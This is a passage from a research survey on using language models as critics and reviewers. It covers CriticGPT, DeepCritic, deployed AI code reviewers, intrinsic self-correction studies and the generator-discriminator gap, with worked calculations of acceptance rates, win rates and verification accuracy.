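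But the joint critiques also contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than those people wrote alone. Some of the model's bad comments must have survived human review. Labelers may have believed them, or left them in because deleting a comment takes effort. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs, but doesn't say how often. Wrong advice also reduced people's accuracy in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, so the danger extends beyond code.

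### Inserted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that the inserted bugs in their study were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than the natural bugs, which models had made on their own. But a labeler had already found each of the natural bugs, so the result does not show that natural bugs are generally easy to catch. The comparison left out natural bugs that every labeler had missed, which matter most for oversight.

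McAleese and colleagues report that this difference led CriticGPT to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A person who inserts a bug also has to be able to describe it, which probably favors mistakes in one identifiable place. Real errors can be spread across many lines, for instance when two parts of a program rely on incompatible assumptions but each looks reasonable by itself. McAleese and colleagues did not test such errors, and the programs they used were short and mostly self-contained. They suggest training models to insert more natural-looking bugs.

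### Critics rewarded for correct verdicts

CriticGPT learned from people's preferences between critiques. If researchers know which answers are wrong, they can instead reward a critic for reaching the correct verdict. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach for step-by-step mathematics solutions in *DeepCritic*. They had noticed that existing models tended to repeat a step's reasoning and then approve it.

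To produce more searching critiques, researchers had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, criticize each step of a solution twice. The second critique had to test the step in another way or look for mistakes in the first critique. The researchers kept only solutions where every second verdict matched the human label. They then merged each pair of critiques and fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,500 complete examples.

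In the filtered data, the first critique approved 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and objected to 738 of 23,706 correct steps (3%), according to the published counts. Both rates were probably higher before filtering, because the researchers discarded the solutions on which the second critique still reached a wrong verdict.

Yang and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning. One version used human labels of which steps were wrong. For another, they had a model complete each solution many times from different points and derived the labels from the results. If most attempts starting before a certain step succeeded and all attempts starting from that step onward failed, they labeled that step the first error. They report that their critic outperformed GPT-4o and other models at locating errors on several benchmarks.

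A correct verdict can still come with a wrong explanation, as in the example Yang and colleagues use to present their critic. The problem concerns four consecutive positive even numbers whose sum is a perfect square. With x as the smallest number and y² as the sum, the solution correctly derives 4x + 12 = y², then claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. They treat this step as wrong. The model without their training approves it, while their critic rejects it on the grounds that y only has to be even.

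The claim is true, because x must also be even. If y is 8, for example, x is 13, which the problem does not allow. If y is 6, the numbers are 6, 8, 10 and 12, and both 4 and 8 are divisible by 4. The solution doesn't properly justify its claim, so a strict grader could reject the step, but the critic's objection is false. Labels that record only which step is wrong do not separate this critique from one with a sound explanation. This matters for oversight because a person is supposed to check the explanation.

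Automated tests can supply the verdicts for code. But *Aletheia* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for models that judge code, says that self-contained programs with suitable tests are scarce and that automatically generated tests often have poor coverage.

### Code review in daily use

Software teams normally review a proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to a program. Many now also have a model comment on it. These models often have access to the whole codebase and can run the program, which CriticGPT could not do.

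OpenAI describes its own reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). They write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. For the new reviewer they put precision ahead of recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want it to make comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

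Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check and wastes another 20 minutes if it is wrong. If it saves an hour of later work when it is right, its expected value is 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. If it saves only five minutes, the expected value is 3 − 10 − 8 = −15 minutes. Even a trivial complaint that is certain to be right can therefore do harm, because checking it takes longer than the five minutes it saves.

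Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance when a critic's verdicts are used to train another model. They would then rather catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that makes the critic oversensitive. A critic tuned for one purpose may therefore be a poor choice for the other.

Giving GPT-5 access to the full codebase and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review helped further. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers judged comments by the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

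#### Measured rates of acceptance and rejection

Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure does not measure the reviewer's precision, because developers may ignore correct comments or make unnecessary changes to satisfy false ones. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and 53% for human-written code. The reviewer also found a larger share of previously known issues in human-written code than in Codex's. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may miss some of the same flaws, but the two sets of code could also differ in difficulty. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

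Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for its own product. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a further step checks their findings to filter out false alarms. After Anthropic introduced the system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may not mark every false finding, so the true error rate could be higher.

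In an independent study, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI code reviewer, from 239 software projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. They rejected 7,570 comments, about 24% of the total, because the problem did not exist. In one of these, CodeRabbit warned of a critical infinite loop in code that loaded successive pages of results. The developer explained that the server signaled when there were no more pages, so the loop would stop.

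These percentages cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of those CodeRabbit made in the selected projects. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and may fix the problem without replying when they agree. GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or brought in another person. This could have turned some neutral replies into rejections. The comments date from 2023 to September 2025, and acceptance rose by about half a percentage point per month over that period.

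Many of the other rejected comments were technically reasonable, but developers had deliberately chosen a simpler solution, preferred a different style, or considered the issue outside the scope of the change. Comments about functional defects were more often invalid, while comments about the code's structure and maintainability more often conflicted with what developers wanted. A reviewer could therefore become more accurate about code and still make many unhelpful comments.

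Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, measured how often someone marked the discussion of a comment as resolved. Among 54,713 comments on Python projects, the rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Whether a discussion was resolved does not establish whether the comment was right. When the researchers read 470 unresolved discussions, they found 67 in which the suggestion was incorrect and 114 in which the developer had accepted it without closing the discussion. The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a ready-made code change, so the measure partly reflects how easy a comment is to act on.

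Developers can also be wrong about which comments are false. In a 2025 talk with the same title as OpenAI's account, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code they don't maintain. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Some comments that researchers count as false alarms may therefore describe real bugs that the developer didn't understand.

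Both Trębacz's talk and OpenAI's written account warn that developers may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. The preference for precision makes this more dangerous, because a reviewer tuned to avoid false alarms withholds findings it is less sure of. A developer who sees no comments cannot tell whether the reviewer found nothing or found a possible problem that fell below the threshold.

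## Whether a model can find and repair flaws in its own answers

It isn't obvious that a model can find flaws in its own answers. As Saunders and colleagues remark, a model that understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it.

Self-critique might still work, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Also, since each token is a random draw, a model that usually does a sum correctly will occasionally write a wrong digit and then build on it. A second pass also gives the model more computation and a chance to approach the problem differently. In an example from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplied the numbers to get 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it first replaced the 8 with 1, the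 remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which left the easier product 24 and led to the right answer, 3.

But a second look won't help if whatever caused the error also hides it. A model that doesn't recognize Steve as a Minecraft character will leave the game out of its summary, and won't notice the omission when it rereads the summary. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, points out that a model's own feedback cannot identify information the model lacks. So how well self-critique works depends on the kinds of errors a model makes, which change as models improve.

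### Larger models and their own answers

Saunders and colleagues compared five models, ranking them by loss after fine-tuning because differences in pretraining made them hard to compare by size. This loss reflects how well each model predicted the labelers' text. More capable models should find more flaws, but their own answers should also contain fewer obvious ones. The share of answers in which labelers found nothing to criticize was less than 15% for the weakest models and more than 30% for the strongest.

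More capable models more often wrote critiques of their own answers that labelers judged helpful, even though their answers were also harder to criticize. This was true both across all answers and when counting only those in which labelers had found a flaw themselves.

However, a critique could count as helpful without naming the answer's worst flaw. Larger models may just be better at pointing out small omissions, so the result doesn't establish that they find their own most serious errors. The training data also contained more critiques of answers from larger models. This could have favored those models, although the researchers believe the effect was minimal.

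Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison on four synthetic tasks, replacing the labelers with an oracle, a program that gives the correct verdict. The models added six-digit numbers, alphabetized words, answered multiple-choice questions about a passage, and looked for values that make a logical formula true (3-SAT). On the addition task, a critique had to identify a wrong digit and give its correct value. The trend was similar for flawed answers but less consistent. They write that they have "no strong reason" to consider the trend fundamental, and that they don't know whether it would persist if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

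However, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a researcher named Li later found that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, whose errors are deeper. The two findings are compatible, because naming some flaw in an answer is easier than repairing a wrong one. Also, as a model improves, the first errors it stops making tend to be the ones it could most easily have corrected.

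### Rewriting an answer with a critique

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help a model improve its answers. They compared conditional refinement, which uses a critique, with direct refinement, which doesn't. For conditional refinement, they sampled several critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Some original answers were already good, so a program kept the original whenever it had a better critiqueability score than the new version, and no person helped during the process.

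Labelers preferred the refined answers from larger models to the originals. Conditional refinement, in which the model revises its answer using a critique, seemed to work better than direct refinement, which uses no critique, but only when the critiques were selected by helpfulness score. Choosing from a larger sample of critiques seemed to help further. Small models gained little or nothing, and their conditional refinements were exceptionally bad when the researchers removed the option of keeping the original answer.

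Selecting from eight critiques takes much more computation than writing one answer, so a fair comparison should give other methods a similar amount. Refinement with a selected critique was competitive with writing eight new answers from scratch and keeping the one with the best critiqueability score. Writing eight direct refinements of the original answer and selecting among those appeared to be the stronger baseline. Saunders and colleagues found that mildly surprising, since a refinement may keep problems in the original answer that a new answer can avoid.

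The measurements were noisy, but they provide little evidence that writing a critique is an efficient way for a model to improve its own answer. Rewriting the answer repeatedly and using the model's own discriminator to choose among the versions may work as well or better.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

By 2023, several research groups had reported large gains from having models review and revise their answers to reasoning problems. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that these gains came from outside help or unfair comparisons. They introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision that relies only on the model's own abilities.

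In their main experiment, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the model once it was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

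| Model and test | First answer | Revised with answer key | Two rounds without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key determines which answers a model revises, the model revises only the wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot fall. On a multiple-choice test, the key also rules out a wrong first choice. A model that gets a five-option question wrong and then guesses among the other four has a one-in-four chance of being right, even if it found no flaw in its first answer.

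Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. One published example asks how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5.00. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when it was then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake in its calculation.

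That instruction implies there is a problem to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91% after two rounds, depending on the wording. The drop amounts to one to three problems, so self-correction evidently didn't help GPT-4-Turbo, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. The open model Llama-2 fell much further, from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

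Huang and colleagues also found that incomplete instructions can make self-correction look better than it is. In one earlier experiment, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt for the first draft did not clearly say that it had to use all of them. After self-correction, the text covered 67.0% of the concepts. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

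The number of attempts also matters when models critique one another, as it did in the refinement experiments. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticize one another's solutions to GSM8K problems. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per problem, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent solutions.

These results concern reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can help with other qualities, such as style or safety, which models may be better at judging. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also argues that the effect varies by task. Outside feedback can help with reasoning too if it contains information the model didn't have, such as an error message showing that a program failed and often where. But Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which even strong models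 failed to repair code after seeing test cases without the desired results for those cases.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find its mistake or because it can't fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and fixing separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded where the first mistake, if any, occurred. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" from its list halfway through. For tasks like word sorting, annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

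GPT-4, the best of five language models, correctly located the first mistake, or recognized that there was none, in 52.9% of the solutions. Having models reason about each step separately did not solve the problem, and it led them to report mistakes in more of the correct solutions, probably because each extra check was another chance for a false alarm.

In the repair test, a program used the annotations to locate the first mistake in each of PaLM 2's solutions. It deleted that step and everything after it, sampled different wording for the step, and let the model finish. Depending on the task, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the program restarted from a random step. Some answers had been right despite a mistake in the reasoning, and restarting from the actual mistake also made fewer of these wrong.

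Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. Their experiment does show that knowing where to restart helps, but most wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even with that information. PaLM 2 also received no explanation of its mistake and didn't have to give one. It only had to produce another version of the step, which it could do without understanding what was wrong with the first.

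In simulations, a model had to locate the error correctly about 60% to 70% of the time before its repairs fixed more answers than they spoiled on most tasks, so GPT-4's 52.9% would not have been enough. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggle to find errors in mathematics even when they can see the correct solution, so being able to solve a problem evidently isn't enough to locate a mistake in someone else's working.

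### Training models to correct themselves

None of the models that Huang and colleagues tested had been trained specifically for self-correction. Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did train Gemini 1.5 Flash this way. Before this training, the model solved 52.6% of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. It corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of all problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

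Training on examples of corrections had little effect. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong solutions paired with correct ones, its second attempts were only 1.8 points more accurate than its first. When they added pairs of correct solutions to teach the model to leave good answers alone, it stopped fixing wrong answers as well as spoiling correct ones. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, and what the fine-tuned model learned from them did not carry over well to its own mistakes.

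Kumar and colleagues trained the model on its own attempts with reinforcement learning, using an answer key to set the reward. If the reward depended only on correct answers, the model could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it. To prevent this, they began by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. They then trained both attempts, with a bonus for improving from the first to the second. The answer key was available only during training, so in the test the model had to judge for itself whether to change its answer.

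After training, the model's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first, whereas before training they had been 11.2 points less accurate. The difference between these results is the paper's headline figure of 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. It corrected wrong answers on only slightly more problems than before, about 5.8% compared with 4.6%. The trained model also made fewer errors on its first attempt, so these corrections covered a larger proportion of its errors, but still only about one in seven.

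This is evidence that models' inability to correct their own reasoning is not permanent. Huang and colleagues had claimed only that models could not do it "yet". It is weaker evidence about self-critique, because in the published examples the model writes a new solution without describing what was wrong with the old one. A reader would have to compare the two to find the error.

### Inserted errors and natural errors

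A model may also fail to correct an error in its own answer that it would recognize elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui inserted identical errors into either a model's own output or text from outside. Models often corrected the error in the outside text but continued from the same error in their own without correcting it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an average blind-spot rate of 64.5% for the 14 open models without reasoning training in Tsui's study. Models corrected more of the errors when forced to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they must have had some ability to do so.

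*Cross-Context Review* recommends having the model review its work in a new session, where the work appears as outside text. The critic in the 2022 study already read answers this way, so it may have avoided this blind spot. But a new session doesn't add to the model's knowledge, so the model will still miss flaws it doesn't know enough to recognize.

Developers train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer, so these models can correct themselves before giving a first answer. The reasoning often includes remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" Some of these reversals catch real errors, but others are redundant or replace good reasoning with bad. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) includes reasoning models in its test of whether a further revision helps after this deliberation, but its design does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

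*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined how reasoning models recover from errors. The researchers had GPT-5 write a false calculation for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed it in the tested model's reasoning as if that model had written it. The tested model continued from there and gave its final answer. The researchers checked separately whether the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer were right.

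In one example, a false sum led a model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but it then gave the correct final answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, recovered in this way on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of problems from the harder MATH benchmark. They corrected the error within their reasoning on less than 6% of GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, corrected it within its reasoning far more often, on 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of MATH problems.

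Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries evidence of a "hidden critique ability". They considered whether the models had memorized the answers, but the effect persisted on new, unpublished problems. It also persisted when they hid the question while the models wrote their final answers, so the models weren't just solving the problem again. But a model could still redo the sums in its earlier reasoning. If it first wrote 3 + 4 = 6 and then writes 3 + 4 = 7, it will reach the right answer whether or not it detected the error.

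#### Why natural errors are harder to correct

When no errors were inserted, the same models rarely reached a right answer after wrong reasoning. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K and less than 1% in every other case. These rates are shares of all problems, including the many where the reasoning was right and needed no recovery. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning ended wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, so it recovered from about 11% of its failures. Across all four models and both tests, the share of failures recovered ranges from 0% to 11%.

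The difference from the inserted errors is still large, but the two kinds of error are not directly comparable. The researchers inserted errors into easy and hard problems alike, whereas natural errors probably occur mostly on hard ones. A capable model would also rarely write 3 + 4 = 6 by itself, and it has already had a chance to notice any natural error that remains at the end of its reasoning. It may have missed the error because the weakness that caused it also kept the model from seeing it, or simply because the problem was too hard.

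#### Making models more critical

Phan and colleagues recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They took the average activations in runs that had silently recovered from an inserted error and subtracted the average from ordinary successful runs. They call the difference a critique vector. Adding it to a model's activations while the model checked a benchmark of mathematics solutions raised accuracy at locating mistakes by about 5%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy. With the vector added, Qwen3-4B recovered from almost 90% of the inserted GSM8K errors, compared with 77% without it.

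The vector therefore affects how models handle errors, but some of the effect may be a general tendency to reject solutions, since in a few cases it made a model more likely to reject correct ones. The gains on ordinary problems were modest. On a 30-question competition test from 2024, the largest model's score rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a difference of one correct answer. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from arithmetic slips may transfer poorly to competition problems, where errors come from missing knowledge.

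### Whether critics are worse at judging their own work

A more direct way to look for shared blind spots is to compare how well a critic judges its own reasoning with how well it judges other models' reasoning. In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for questions about audio recordings. They collected 3,872 chains of reasoning from six models and labeled every step as correct or wrong, using two other models and human reviewers. A wrong step might report a sound that isn't in the recording or misidentify a speaker's emotion.

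When each of the six models then acted as a critic, four were worse at telling correct from wrong steps in their own reasoning than in the other models' reasoning, and two were better. The drop on their own reasoning was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best critics overall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may fail in similar ways when generating and verifying, so that it accepts the same flawed assumptions as a critic that it made as a writer.

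Their comparison can't separate this explanation from a simpler one. A strong model probably makes subtler mistakes than a weak one, so its reasoning may be harder for any critic to judge. Strong critics would then do worse on their own reasoning even without a special blindness to it, because the other chains they judged came mostly from weaker models. To test for a shared blind spot, researchers would need to compare how well a model and equally capable critics judge that model's reasoning.

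## Recognizing a bad answer versus producing a good one

A model that can tell its better answers from its worse ones can improve its output without learning anything new, by writing several answers to a question, scoring each and keeping the highest-scoring one. Saunders and colleagues used the size of this improvement to measure how well a model recognizes its own bad answers. They call the improvement the generator-discriminator gap, or GD gap.

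### Measuring the GD gap

The GD gap is D − G, where G is the average quality of a single answer from the model and D is the average quality of the answers the model selects from its own samples. To measure D, the researchers sample N answers to each question, have the same model give each one a critiqueability score, and keep the answer with the lowest score, because a high score means the model predicts a flaw. This is called best-of-N selection, and the main results of the 2022 study use N = 2. A discriminator that picks at random has a gap of zero, and one that tends to pick the worse answer has a negative gap.

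Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and writes two answers to each. Both will be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, one answer is right and one is wrong. The discriminator can only make a difference in these mixed pairs. If it picks the right answer from 75% of them, the accuracy of the selected answers is

0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72.

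G is 0.60 and D is 0.72, so the GD gap is 12 percentage points. A perfect discriminator would pick the right answer from every mixed pair and reach 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84, so this discriminator achieves half the possible gain.

The gap depends on the number of mixed pairs as well as on the discriminator. If the model were right 95% of the time, fewer than 10% of the pairs would be mixed, and even a perfect discriminator would add less than five points. If the model always got the same 60% of the questions right and the other 40% wrong, there would be no mixed pairs. Its GD gap would then be zero, even if it could recognize all its wrong answers. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell good answers from bad.

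#### Win rates

Saunders and colleagues measured answer quality in several ways. Labelers rated answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the answers in which nobody found a flaw. They also calculated the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. G always has a win rate of 0.5, which makes it easier to compare models of different abilities.

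The highest possible win rate is

1 − 1/(2N).

This formula holds if the rival is drawn at random from the same N answers. With probability 1/N, the rival is the selected answer itself, which counts as a tie; otherwise a perfect discriminator's choice wins. With N = 2, the ceiling is 0.75. Against a newly written answer, the ceiling would be lower, N/(N + 1), or about 0.67 for N = 2, because the new answer is sometimes better than both of the others.

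When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate follows from the two accuracies:

win rate = (1 + accuracy of selected answers − accuracy of G) / 2.

In the worked example, this gives a win rate of (1 + 0.72 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.56. The perfect discriminator, with an accuracy of 0.84, has a win rate of 0.62, well below 0.75, because more than half of the pairs contain no better answer to choose. The first discriminator's gain of 0.06 over 0.5 is therefore half the largest gain any discriminator could achieve here.

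#### Why the researchers did not use accuracy

A discriminator's accuracy depends heavily on which answers it judges. Labelers found flaws in more of the weaker models' summaries, so a discriminator that calls every summary flawed would be more than 85% accurate on the weakest models' summaries and less than 70% accurate on the strongest models'. Best-of-N is less simple than counting correct verdicts, but it avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the discriminator's scores.

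A discriminator can also achieve high accuracy by separating easy questions from hard ones. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. A discriminator that approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one is correct 80% of the time. But it can't choose between two answers to the same question, so its GD gap is zero.

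Developers who plan to train a model against a discriminator or reward model can first use best-of-N to check whether selecting answers by its scores produces better ones. This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning and can reveal the same kind of failure. The more answers are sampled, the more likely it is that one of them has a flaw the discriminator fails to detect and gets an undeservedly good score. Saunders and colleagues mention this over-optimization as one way the GD gap can become negative.

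### What the 2022 study found

The GD gap was positive on summaries and on the synthetic tasks, except where a model could not do the task at all. The exception follows from the method, since a discriminator cannot select a right answer if the model never produces one. On summaries, the gap may have been slightly larger for more capable models, but Saunders and colleagues do not claim a clear trend.

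The models ranked their own answers better than chance, but they had all been separately trained to discriminate, so the result does not show that they could do this without such training. For the synthetic tasks, they were trained on 100,000 examples of answers judged by an oracle, in addition to the 100,000 examples that taught them to answer. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what the models learned from those judgments rather than a general tendency for recognizing a good answer to be easier than producing one.

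The labelers who judged the summaries are another source of uncertainty, because the assistance experiment showed that they overlook flaws. If the discriminator learned to overlook the same flaws, it could select summaries that labelers prefer but that are no better. This can't happen on the synthetic tasks, where the oracle judges quality.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Many researchers now use the broader term "generation-verification gap" when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap: computational, factual and aesthetic.

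A computational gap between producing an answer and checking one comes from the structure of the problem, as with problems in NP. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash function, which turns a text into a short scrambled code. Computing the code is quick, so that task may have no gap. Finding a text that produces a given code can be practically impossible, but anyone can check a proposed text by running the function.

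An aesthetic gap exists when people can recognize quality but can't produce or explain it. Most people who admire the Sistine Chapel, for example, could not have painted it. Similarly, a model can rate a stronger model's answers above its own without being able to match them. This kind of gap is hard to study because there is no objective measure of quality.

Gaps on factual questions resemble the difference between recognizing a name on a list and remembering it unprompted. To confirm that Paris is the capital of France, a model has to choose once between "yes" and "no". To name the capital, it has to choose the right token from its whole vocabulary, and a longer answer requires several such choices in a row. Davidson and colleagues also cite a result from statistical learning theory that learning the boundary between two categories is generally easier than learning the full distribution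 of what belongs in them.

Yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess. If half the proposed answers are wrong, a coin flip gives the correct verdict half the time, whereas a random guess at the score of a basketball game is almost always wrong. Davidson and colleagues define a corrected measure that subtracts the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. If users propose a wrong answer 10% of the time, for instance, a model that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time, so a useful verifier has to beat 90%. The verification accuracies they report give equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%. Comparing these accuracies directly with the share of questions a model answers correctly makes the gap look larger than it is.

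#### How models learn and lose facts

To find out when factual gaps appear, Davidson and colleagues taught models 150 invented facts, such as that a remedy called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact, all written as statements. They then tested whether the models could name the cure, confirm it when someone proposed it, and reject a wrong one.

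All of the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For part of training, a model could verify a fact with accuracy well above chance yet almost never state it when asked. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

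The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models quickly lost the ability to state the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher accuracy, especially in the larger models. A model may therefore still recognize an answer it can no longer produce.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training text with new ones. When asked an open question, the models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and do not find it surprising, because the new training text never stated that the old answer was wrong. Real updates seldom do either. A report that a company has a new chief executive, for example, may not mention the old one. A discriminator that accepts both answers may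 be little help in choosing between them.

#### Facts in larger models

Davidson and colleagues couldn't control the training data of larger commercial models, so they compared widely published facts with less published ones. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least covered facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could often verify it but not produce it, and with enough coverage they could do both. The models reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

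On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim. Davidson and colleagues calculate that the model would confirm only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. They multiplied the separate rates, which assumes that the model's two verdicts are independent.

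Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their answers or how accurately they verified answers overall. The gap was wider in smaller models distilled from larger ones. On share prices, models from both families were more than 90% accurate, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict, so a second model was not a fully independent check.

The researchers tested these models for the multi-verse state with questions about the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because the models may have confused similar facts. Also, each week's chart remained true for that week, so no song's position was corrected.

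These studies suggest why a model might recognize a right answer it can't produce, but they don't directly test whether it can improve its own answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be checked and did not evaluate best-of-N. If a model never produces the right basketball score, best-of-N can't select it, even if the model would have recognized it.

### How the gap varies with scale and task

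Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used a definition closer to the GD gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f).

In this formula, f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average quality of the answers. When the same model does both jobs, the formula measures how much the model can improve its answers by checking them. For each question, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers and had the model judge each one. They then compared the accuracy of the answers that passed a threshold with that of all 128. Unlike Saunders and colleagues, they used models without fine-tuning and gave them only four examples in the prompt.

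They also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement still possible. In the worked example, selection raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, a gain of 12 out of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is 30%. This makes comparisons with a strong model fairer, because a strong model has less room to improve and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

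On mathematics problems, the relative gap, but not the absolute gap, grew steadily with pretraining compute when the model explained its reasoning and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Some medium-sized models gained nothing when they only labeled answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" but did gain when they reasoned first. Scores were also generous, with every model giving 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

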